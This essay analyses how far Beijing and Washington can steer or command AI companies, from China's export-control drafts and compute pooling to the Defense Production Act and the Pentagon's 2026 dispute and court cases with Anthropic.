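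The immediate penalty was small, since the listing does not stop ordinary business. The Pentagon may not contract directly with a listed company, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services produced by such a company, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Investors may take a listing as a warning of further restrictions. On 22 June, China's commerce ministry put ten American companies on its own export control list.

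The most detailed public allegations against Alibaba come from a White House memo that the Financial Times reported in November 2025. According to Asia Times' summary, the memo accused Alibaba of giving the PLA access to customers' IP addresses, payment records and Wi-Fi information. It also said employees had passed on AI services and knowledge of software flaws that developers had not yet fixed. Alibaba called the accusations a malicious public relations effort to undermine recently improved trade relations. It also rejected the June listing and said it operated independently of the military. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of misusing national security to discriminate against foreign businesses.

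If the memo is accurate, Alibaba helped the PLA in ways that no public contract would reveal. But the published account summarizes secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check. It also does not establish whether Alibaba's managers ordered the help, officials demanded it, or a few employees acted on their own. The public case against Baidu is weaker because the memo concerns only Alibaba.

### Are the companies part of the state?

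Johnson thinks the distinction between private companies and the state has largely broken down in China. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI development should make full use of the "new national system", an update of the whole-nation system, which concentrates national resources on one technical goal. In June the industry ministry set out plans for this, covering computing power, industrial data and technical standards. Johnson expects "quasi-private" companies such as DeepSeek to share data and coordinate their research with state priorities in return for capital, contracts and access to state data, an arrangement he calls "unambiguous state integration".

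Carnegie's Singer and Sheehan find more bargaining. In their account, Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they fear falling behind. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 came when leaders felt confident. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when China's economy was weak and new American chip controls threatened its AI industry.

The following April, the internet regulator proposed rules requiring AI developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and outputs. No developer could have met that standard. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published objections, and technology companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final rules, issued in July, were softer and adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

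Yu describes a similar idea, "managed pluralism," and connects it with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state plans the electricity, data centers and training of researchers, and companies compete to make the models. Local governments also compete with each other, so even the state's part of the work does not follow a single chain of command.

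The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the system "state steering" and argues that Beijing has less need to seize companies because it has many other ways to influence them. Seizure could also drive away the engineers and weaken the commercial motivation that made the companies useful. The essay predicts that even in a crisis, Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, control over computing power and direct instructions.

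The two sides agree that the state sets the direction and rewards companies for following it. They differ mainly over how far a company can refuse what officials want, or change it.

Singer and Sheehan have better evidence on that point, because readers can compare the 2023 rules from before and after the lobbying. Johnson relies mostly on plans and official statements from the spring of 2025, which are good evidence of what leaders wanted but not of what companies later did. The intellectual property rule he cites covers only companies in major state projects. Still, the lobbying succeeded when Beijing was worried about falling behind, and Singer and Sheehan say a more confident leadership would be harder to persuade.

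The Cairo Review essay also says there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas American agencies openly use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The public contracts fit that claim, but the allegations against Alibaba, if true, would count against it. Chinese secrecy makes it hard to know how much weight to give the absence of evidence.

Beijing's relationship with AI companies is usually closer to steering than to integration, but the companies are not free to ignore the government. Ant Group could not go ahead with its share sale, and Manus has since split from Meta. When leaders care enough about an outcome, a company can try to change their minds before they decide but has little hope of defying them afterwards.

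### The 2026 talks on overseas access

A dispute over foreign sales gave Beijing a chance to use this power on the leading model developers. On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had spent the past month discussing possible limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by The Straits Times, lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) among the companies at the meetings. The meetings also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

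The commerce ministry led the talks. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Later in July, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting companies about chip technology and training data. TechRepublic's summary, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), says one aim was to keep important technology from coming under Western ownership.

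Washington's example may have been part of Beijing's motive. The US government was already working with Anthropic on access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Trivium China's consultancy note *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted a similar say over who could use Chinese companies' most dangerous tools.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The ministry called the draft routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead presents the draft as part of China's competition with Washington.

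The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classifies as "core data", and restrict those trained on the less sensitive category of "important data". It would also ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defense, critical information infrastructure or core government work. A large model could face controls if it passed any one of three thresholds, as Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports from a post by an account linked to state television:

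- Its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing.
- It has more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
- Its capabilities rank in the global top ten.

The first two thresholds will cover more models as the technology advances. The third rises as the best models improve, so it could no longer apply to a model that falls out of the top ten. But somebody would have to decide which models belong in the top ten, and that could give officials considerable discretion.

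The draft is much milder than the strictest option from the summer. A bank in Singapore could still use a restricted Chinese model through an app or a programming interface, but the developer might need a license before the bank could install the model on its own servers. The controls would not cover a model whose weights were already public. The ministry also promised easier procedures, including automatic licenses, for some exports of open-source technology and for Chinese companies' own data centers abroad.

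These exemptions protect much of what Chinese developers sell overseas. They may reflect lobbying, as the softer rules of 2023 did, but the public record does not show what the companies asked for. Officials also had their own reasons to keep foreign customers, since widespread use of Chinese models increases China's influence.

Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on 16 October, before the new list took effect. The requirement also covers exports already under way. Within a week, the account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". That wording suggests registration worked as a form of permission, even though the ministries had presented it as an interim requirement. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about the announcement.

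Public comments closed on 15 November, and news outlets had not reported a final list by early December. The outcome so far is a checkpoint, and the government has the most leverage before a model's release, because it can punish a company for publishing the weights but cannot recall the copies. Z.ai, which had taken part in the summer talks, made the weights of its GLM-5.3 model public in October, around the time the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

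## What would a Soviet-style mobilization of China's AI firms look like?

Export registration lets Beijing hold a model back, but it doesn't put several companies' chips and engineers to work on one model. Beijing would need powers like those Beria's committee had over Soviet factories and physicists to do that. It already has some of these powers. It mobilized the country to develop nuclear weapons in the 1960s and is doing the same for chipmaking today, but there is no public sign that it has mobilized its AI companies in this way.

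### The parts Beijing has and the parts it lacks

| Soviet function | Exists in China now | Beijing could order quickly | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top committee | The Central Science and Technology Commission | A smaller group for AI alone | A state agency that already runs the laboratories |
| First claim on industrial output | National monitoring of compute and a state marketplace for it | Priority for one project at state data centers and domestic chip plants | A captive foreign source of the scarcest input, as Eastern Europe was for uranium |
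| Assigned labor | Staff at state institutes; limits on some travel abroad | Transfers of engineers from companies | A camp system supplying the workers, which the project would not need |
| Secrecy | Classified projects; export controls | A ban on publishing new weights and research | A closed field, since much of the work is already public |
| Rewards and penalties | Bonuses, contracts, fines and investigations | State honors; more prosecutions | The state as the only employer |

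The Communist Party created its Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, explain that the Commission absorbed several weaker coordinating groups and, unlike them, can issue rules in its own name. But it is responsible for all of Chinese science and technology, while Beria's committee had one task. Naughton and colleagues estimate that China has as many as fifty national projects of this kind, along with hundreds of provincial ones. That many projects can't all have first claim on resources.

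Xi could set up a smaller group for AI by decree. Creating an equivalent of the First Main Directorate would be harder, because most of the people who know how to train a frontier model work for companies.

China's monitoring of computing power is a rough modern equivalent of the Soviet planners' tables of steel and machinery. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it could now monitor computing power across the country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). A national platform is also linking the computing services of 31 provincial-level regions. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) gives its purpose as "to centrally pool the nation's computing resources".

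So far the platform is a marketplace, with more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) describes a decades-long plan to make computing as easy to get as electricity. Seeing where the spare capacity is brings officials closer to being able to assign it, and The Cairo Review points out that the current Five-Year Plan mentions national monitoring and dispatch of compute. But a chief engineer at a government research academy said in September that policy attention had moved from building data centers to whether anyone can schedule and use them, which suggests that scheduling is still a problem.

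The three state telecom carriers would have to obey an order to free their computers for a single project. Alibaba probably would too, though this would disrupt service to its customers. But Beijing could not force Nvidia to deliver chips.

China's current secrecy rules are far looser than those of a Soviet closed city. When the commerce ministry proposed its export controls in October, it said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, AsiaOne reports. Beijing could quickly forbid companies to publish new weights. It might also punish technology theft under the national security law, an idea raised in the summer talks with AI companies, according to The Straits Times.

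A Soviet physicist who fell out with the state had nowhere else to work. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, reports that China has 5,100 AI companies and that the larger ones offer millions to lure researchers from rivals. A mobilized lab would have to match those offers or stop other companies from making them.

### From the bomb to the chip machine

The best-known product of the whole-nation system is China's "Two Bombs, One Satellite" weapons program, which built an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. By 1962 the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help, and the ministry in charge of the bomb could not get what it needed from other ministries. Mao Zedong approved a fifteen-member Central Special Commission led by Premier Zhou Enlai.

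*Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system* (Jiang, 2025) describes how the Commission coordinated 26 ministries, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, institutes and universities. In January 1963, for example, the ministry reported to the Commission on its uranium mines, which were holding up the program. In March the Commission issued eight decisions on the most urgent problems.

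The government also shelved its nuclear submarine and paused construction of its plutonium plant to concentrate on uranium-235. It did not resume work on the submarine until 1965, after the first bomb had worked. According to ThePrint, Zhou allowed only eight people to know the date of the first test. The bomb was code-named "Miss Qiu", and the test tower was called her "dressing table".

Jiang says that hardly anyone bargained over an assignment, and that people and whole units reported the same day if the state ordered them to. He contrasts Chinese factories with DuPont, which was slow to accept the plutonium job. Jiang was a Party official at a uranium plant and wants the government to bring the Commission back, so his account is probably too favorable. People who disliked their orders in Mao's China also had good reason not to say so.

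Beijing revived the approach after Western countries cut off technology in 1989, and again after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Naughton and colleagues see the present Commission as the fourth version, and each version followed a threat from abroad. They point out that the earlier campaigns had a few narrow military goals and relied heavily on absorbing and copying foreign technology.

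The new version uses more contracts and competition. The government sets a target and makes one organization responsible for reaching it. That organization leads a group of companies, institutes and universities. Private companies often have a minor role. In a project to make high-frequency chips from gallium nitride, a state defense company led 21 participants. Eleven of them were businesses, and only two of those were private.

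The most ambitious known example is China's attempt to copy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. People who knew the project gave it the nickname "Manhattan Project".

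The government runs it, and Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. State media have named Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission, as the official in charge of the wider chip strategy. Many Soviet methods reappear in a milder form:

- **Labor:** The project recruited former ASML engineers. A wider drive to hire chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home.
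- **Secrecy:** Some recruits got identity cards in false names and had to use the aliases at work, even with former colleagues they recognized. Teams inside Huawei do not know what the others are doing.
- **Discipline:** Huawei staff on chip teams often sleep on site and cannot go home during the working week. Cameras film about 100 recent graduates as they take parts from foreign machines to pieces, and those who put one back together get a bonus.

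The machine produced the right kind of light but had not made a working chip when Reuters described it. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team was struggling to get precise enough optics, much as Beria's project had struggled to get uranium. Reuters' account of the machine comes entirely from anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the government commented.

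### Why chips and not models?

A committee can set a clear goal for chipmaking because ASML's lithography machine already exists. Officials can specify what they want and check whether the prototype does it. ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, and a Chinese equivalent will still be useful if it arrives in 2030. A copy of today's best AI model, ordered by a government for delivery in 2030, would be far out of date when it arrived.

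Some Chinese experts also doubt that the whole-nation system suits every task. Li Zhe, a researcher whom Naughton and colleagues cite, says it is generally unsuitable for technology that companies develop to compete in a market and for basic research that depends on free exploration. Building frontier models involves a good deal of both kinds of work.

Private investors are also more willing to fund models than chipmaking equipment. A model developer can find customers soon after a release, while a company trying to copy ASML's machine would spend money for many years before it sold anything. And domestic chips would help every Chinese developer, whereas money for one lab mainly helps that lab.

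In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that Beijing cares much more about frontier models than this suggests. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Johnson traces the goal of AGI from a 2017 national plan to a cabinet plan of August 2025 with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In his account, the state builds computing centers, pays for research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to use these to build working systems.

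That is good evidence that the leadership wants frontier AI. But it also describes a division of labor in which companies still build the models, which is consistent with a state effort focused on chips and data centers. A secret program for models could also exist. Beijing generally classifies the details of its whole-nation projects, and Reuters reported on the chip machine only after the prototype was complete.

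### Three ways to organize it

Beijing could absorb one lab into a state body, pool compute across companies that stay separate, or run a secret program inside a conglomerate. It has announced no plan to do any of these with a frontier model, so the answers below are inferences from how the companies and the chip project work.

| | Absorb one lab | Pool compute | Secret program in a conglomerate |
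|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the assets? | The state owns the weights, but other companies may own the chips | Each company keeps its chips; a lead company owns the new model | The conglomerate, at least on paper |
| Who operates them? | The state body, with the lab's former staff | The companies run the data centers, and the lead company trains the model | An isolated team of the conglomerate's employees |
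| Who allocates the output? | The top committee | The state divides the compute, and the companies bargain over access to the model | The Party leadership |
| Who has release authority? | The Party leadership | The lead company, with state approval | The Party leadership |

**Absorbing a lab** would give the state the clearest control. One possible home is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and two ministries helped set up in 2020 with Peking and Tsinghua universities. If the state moved DeepSeek there, outsiders would soon know, because company records would change, investors would want compensation and foreign users would ask who was reading their data.

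The Cairo Review essay warns that a lab with privileged access to state compute could still fall behind if it lost its best researchers. Lin notes that nearly all of China's frontier AI companies are within a two-hour flight of one another, so an unhappy researcher would not have to go far to join another. Beijing could forbid other companies to hire from the lab, but then the lab would keep some researchers who wanted to leave.

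**Pooling compute** would disrupt the companies less. Beijing's city government proposed a small version in its 2023 AGI measures, which called for managing compute across several clouds. From outside, a national pool might look like a shortage, with cloud customers waiting longer or paying more. Analysts could see new data centers in satellite images without knowing whose work they were running.

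The companies would have a strong incentive to contribute as little as possible. Alibaba would not want to give its best chips to a model that might end up belonging to Tencent. It could offer older chips or claim that its own services needed the better ones, and the ministry might be able to tell that a chip was busy but not whether the work was useful. Soviet ministers had similar incentives, which the Special Committee countered with threats.

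Combining chips from across the country would also be technically difficult. Thousands of chips constantly exchange results during training, so chips in distant provinces are much less useful than the same number in one building. Different makes of chip also need different software. China Mobile's general manager said in September that the company would work on linking different kinds of hardware and scheduling work across regions, so the national network may not yet be able to act as one machine.

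**A secret program inside a conglomerate** would be the hardest to detect. Huawei is the obvious candidate, since it designs chips, has its own cloud and models, and already coordinates China's lithography work. Its ordinary business would provide cover. Outsiders might notice that well-known researchers had stopped publishing, or that a data center used a lot of electricity but had no apparent customers.

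Secrecy could damage the research, however. Isolated teams can each copy part of a machine whose design is known, but researchers trying a new training method need to know what has failed elsewhere. The leadership might also learn about problems late. Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on the progress of the chip work, and if one conglomerate held a secret monopoly, those leaders would have no domestic rival's results to compare with its own.

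Pooling seems the most likely first step, because it can start small and Beijing can reverse it. If the companies were slow to cooperate, the state could then move the work to a single organization.

### How big would the pool be?

Rhodium estimates that Chinese spending on AI infrastructure will total about $139 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, the most of any American company. If Beijing could pool everything its companies are spending, it would have 63 percent of Amazon's budget. That is about the size of Meta's budget, which is between $135 billion and $145 billion.

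Beijing could not use all of this compute for one model, because people and businesses rely on the same data centers. The Chinese companies do not publish how much compute their existing services need, so the shares below are assumptions.

| Share needed for existing services | Left for one project | As a share of Amazon's whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | $139 billion | 63% |
| 30% | $97 billion | 44% |
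| 50% | $70 billion | 32% |
| 70% | $42 billion | 19% |

In the 50 percent case, Amazon could match the Chinese national project with a third of its own budget. But Amazon also has customers to serve, and if it too kept back half its budget for them, the Chinese project would again have 63 percent as much as Amazon had left.

The project would still be huge by Chinese standards. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made 208 billion yuan (about $31 billion) of capital investments in the first half of 2026. At that pace, their total capital investment for the year would be about $62 billion, which is less than half the national pool. Pooling would not close the gap with the United States, but it could give one Chinese lab far more resources than it has now.

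Spending is a rough guide to compute. Amazon's figure covers all its capital investment, including warehouses, while Rhodium's covers only AI infrastructure, so comparing them makes China look weaker than it is. The usual totals also omit some Chinese spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent recorded about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments under operating cash flow, separate from its 59 billion yuan of capital spending.

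Other differences favor the Americans. A single year's budget excludes the chips a company already owns, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have made more than $2 trillion in capital investments over their lifetimes. American companies can also buy the best chips openly, while a Chinese company may pay more for a worse chip or rent a good one abroad, where Beijing could not easily requisition it.

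Counting computing capacity directly avoids some of these problems. China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, according to Xinhua, or about 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second. October's draft export controls set a training threshold of 10^26 operations. All of China's capacity, running at full speed, could perform that many in about 13 hours. One percent of it, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, would take a little over four months. These are loose estimates, since a chip's rated speed depends on how precise its arithmetic has to be.

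China therefore has plenty of compute in total for a training run of that size, and a large company could do one without any mobilization. Pooling chips would help Beijing only if it wanted a much larger run, or many experiments at once, and could put enough good chips in one place.

### Would command speed China up?

The best argument for state command is that chips are scarce. Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. A company with more money can ordinarily outbid the others, but when export controls and limited factory capacity fix the supply, any extra chips one developer gets come largely at the expense of another. A committee could give the chips to the lab that would use them best, but it would first have to know which lab that was.

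Chinese companies also duplicate a lot of work. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other parts of the tech industry that have started building their own language models, as if Apple, Epic Games and DoorDash had all done the same. According to Lin, more than thirty provincial governments are backing rival developers. In its AI plan, Anhui province gives competition with other regions as the reason for its investments.

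The companies have also cut prices. ByteDance reduced the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro by 75 percent in 2026. The cuts helped customers but left the developers with less money for their next models. A state could stop the price cuts by setting prices or merging the weaker companies.

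Engineers in a mobilized project would know roughly what they were trying to build, as the Soviet physicists did after Hiroshima. American companies show what their models can do every time they release one, and Chinese developers can learn from the models' answers. But if a committee ordered a lab to match this year's American model, it would have to revise the order before the lab finished. If the Chinese project ever took the lead, its engineers would no longer have a more advanced model to copy.

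State funding might also be steadier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that fears about five American companies' spending, which could reach $828 billion this year, contributed to a huge fall in share prices. Beijing would not face the same pressure from shareholders. But investors' fears are sometimes justified, and a state project could keep spending on a bad idea for longer.

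The first argument against state command is that the state could choose the wrong lab. Much of the work that looks duplicated across competing labs is how a country finds out which team is good. Lin argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has, and DeepSeek's history supports him. Its R1 model, released in early 2025, was the first Chinese model widely regarded as a frontier breakthrough. A committee choosing a single national lab in 2023 could easily have picked a better-known company and given it DeepSeek's chips.

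State command would also reduce the firms' revenue. Alibaba could not rent out the cloud chips that a state project took, and it, Tencent and Baidu already spend more than they bring in. The government could afford to compensate them, since all Chinese AI investment is only about 0.6 percent of the economy. But it would then have to decide how much compute to give hospitals, factories and shopping sites, which now decide for themselves how much to buy.

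Foreign developers would be harder to replace. Xinhua reports that by early August, Chinese models had received the most requests for fifteen weeks in a row on services that mainly offer overseas users a choice of models. Requests measure use rather than income, and low prices help to explain the lead. Still, developers who build on Chinese open-weight models find faults, write tools and give China influence abroad. Many would stop if the next version were secret, or if they thought the Chinese government had trained it.

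State command could well help with a single large training run over the next year or two. The state would move scarce chips to a strong lab without disturbing the rest of the industry, and few researchers would have time to leave. Command would probably help less the longer it lasted. Mao's government could put off the submarine until the bomb was finished, but an AI model needs a successor within months, so an AI mobilization would have no obvious point at which to resume postponed work.

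This judgment depends on people doing most of the research. The Cairo Review essay notes Anthropic's suggestion that models are getting closer to improving themselves without human help. If they reach that point, losing researchers will matter less and concentrating chips will matter more, which would strengthen the case for state command. The essay also lists events that might lead Beijing to take harder measures, including a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident or a lab defying the state. Perhaps the most important, it says, would be evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on companies whose incentives did not match the state's.

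## How far can Washington command AI firms it does not own?

In 2026 the US government, which does not own Anthropic, threatened to make the company supply the military on terms it had rejected, barred it from military systems, and got two of its models withdrawn worldwide within hours. Like Beijing, Washington has found it much easier to stop an AI company than to make one build something. But American companies can sue the government, as Anthropic did.

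### What the Defense Production Act allows

The broadest law available is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several powers in the act that have very different legal footings.

A priority order puts the government ahead of a company's other customers. Agencies routinely use these orders, including for software. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, it would have to answer the government's requests first. The government would get the same product as everyone else, only sooner. The government could presumably send a similar order to Amazon or Google for computing time.

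The president can also require a capable company to accept a contract it doesn't want. Groves spent months persuading DuPont to build Hanford, and in theory a president could use this power to skip that step.

Allocation goes further, because it lets the president decide how to distribute materials, services and facilities. During the Korean War the government used it to divide copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories. The government has barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites. Allocation might let Washington reserve part of the country's data centers for one AI project, much as Beijing might pool its companies' compute. Under the Act, the president can control the general distribution of a material only if he finds it scarce and essential to national defense. Advanced chips might well qualify,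 but no president has tried to use this power on them.

A separate part of the Act lets the government demand information. President Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Donald Trump's administration later rescinded the order. Such reports show officials what a company is building but don't give the government the model or any say over it.

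Anyone who willfully disobeys a priority, contract or allocation order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a company worth $1.5 trillion, though its managers might worry about prison.

The Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the last extension Rozenshtein mentions ran through September 2026. The administration was still relying on the Act in October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) promised up to $150 million for oil refineries, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* covers the same push to raise fuel production. This suggests that Congress renewed the Act, but it does not prove that the Title I power to compel companies survived, because the refinery money comes from Title III, which pays companies to expand production.

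### New terms or a new model?

The government's power to make demands of Anthropic depends on whether it wants the existing model on new terms or a different model. If the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for something the contract forbids, it could demand the same model without the restriction, or demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safety behavior.

On the first demand, the government would argue that dropping a clause does not change the product, because the model's weights stay the same. It could also cite the allocation power, which lets the president set whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no one an unrestricted Claude. The regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, but the Commerce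 Department can override both exceptions.

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government in this argument. That judgment carries some weight because Rozenshtein later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a related case.

Retraining looks much more like ordering a new product. Some federal agencies believe the Act lets them require things a company does not ordinarily make, but Baker objects that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. Courts have also grown skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. The government has one textual argument, which is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

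The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York, ruling under an older and weaker law, refused to order Apple to help. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled free speech question of whether a company expresses its own views when it decides how a model should behave.

If Anthropic dropped a contract clause, the Pentagon could ask Claude to do what the clause had forbidden, but without more training, the model might still refuse or do it badly.

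### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model once the military had it. The limits therefore depended on the Pentagon complying with them.

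In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The Pentagon and Anthropic kept exchanging drafts.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier could have a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other by treating Anthropic as both too dangerous to use and essential.

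Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. Yet the next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon soon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

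The government never issued an order under the Defense Production Act. Hegseth had less need to compel Anthropic because he had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. Similarly, the government had less need to compel DuPont to stay at Hanford because General Electric was willing to take over.

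### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defense procurement provision first enacted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
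| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. In a four-page memo that was the Pentagon's main written justification, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had a back door, and conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings people can't see. The government had also kept working with Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, the company's model for finding security flaws.

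Lin's ruling also set aside Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, because the law he cited covers only certain military technology purchases. The Pentagon could still end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier, as both sides accepted.

The appeals court in Washington considered only the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic could not alter a model already in use, but reasoned that the military will need new versions and that Anthropic decides how to train them. The Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", the judges wrote. They found no bad motive on Anthropic's part but held that the law did not require one. They also decided that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

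Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority was right that the Pentagon depends on Anthropic for new versions of Claude, since it cannot make them itself. The Pentagon and its cloud providers do, however, test each new version before deploying it. The Pentagon would also depend on OpenAI or Google in the same way, so the majority's reasoning would give it grounds to exclude almost any AI company that refused its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, makes a similar complaint about the ruling's breadth in *D.C. Circuit’s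 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a prediction on. For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other government and commercial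 business.

### Who should limit military use?

The Pentagon's case is partly about accountability. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress passes, but they do not choose Anthropic's managers. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a research group that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a supplier that takes on essential military work and keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

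The limits also raised a practical worry. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time if it needed an exception, but an officer facing a missile attack would not want to wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

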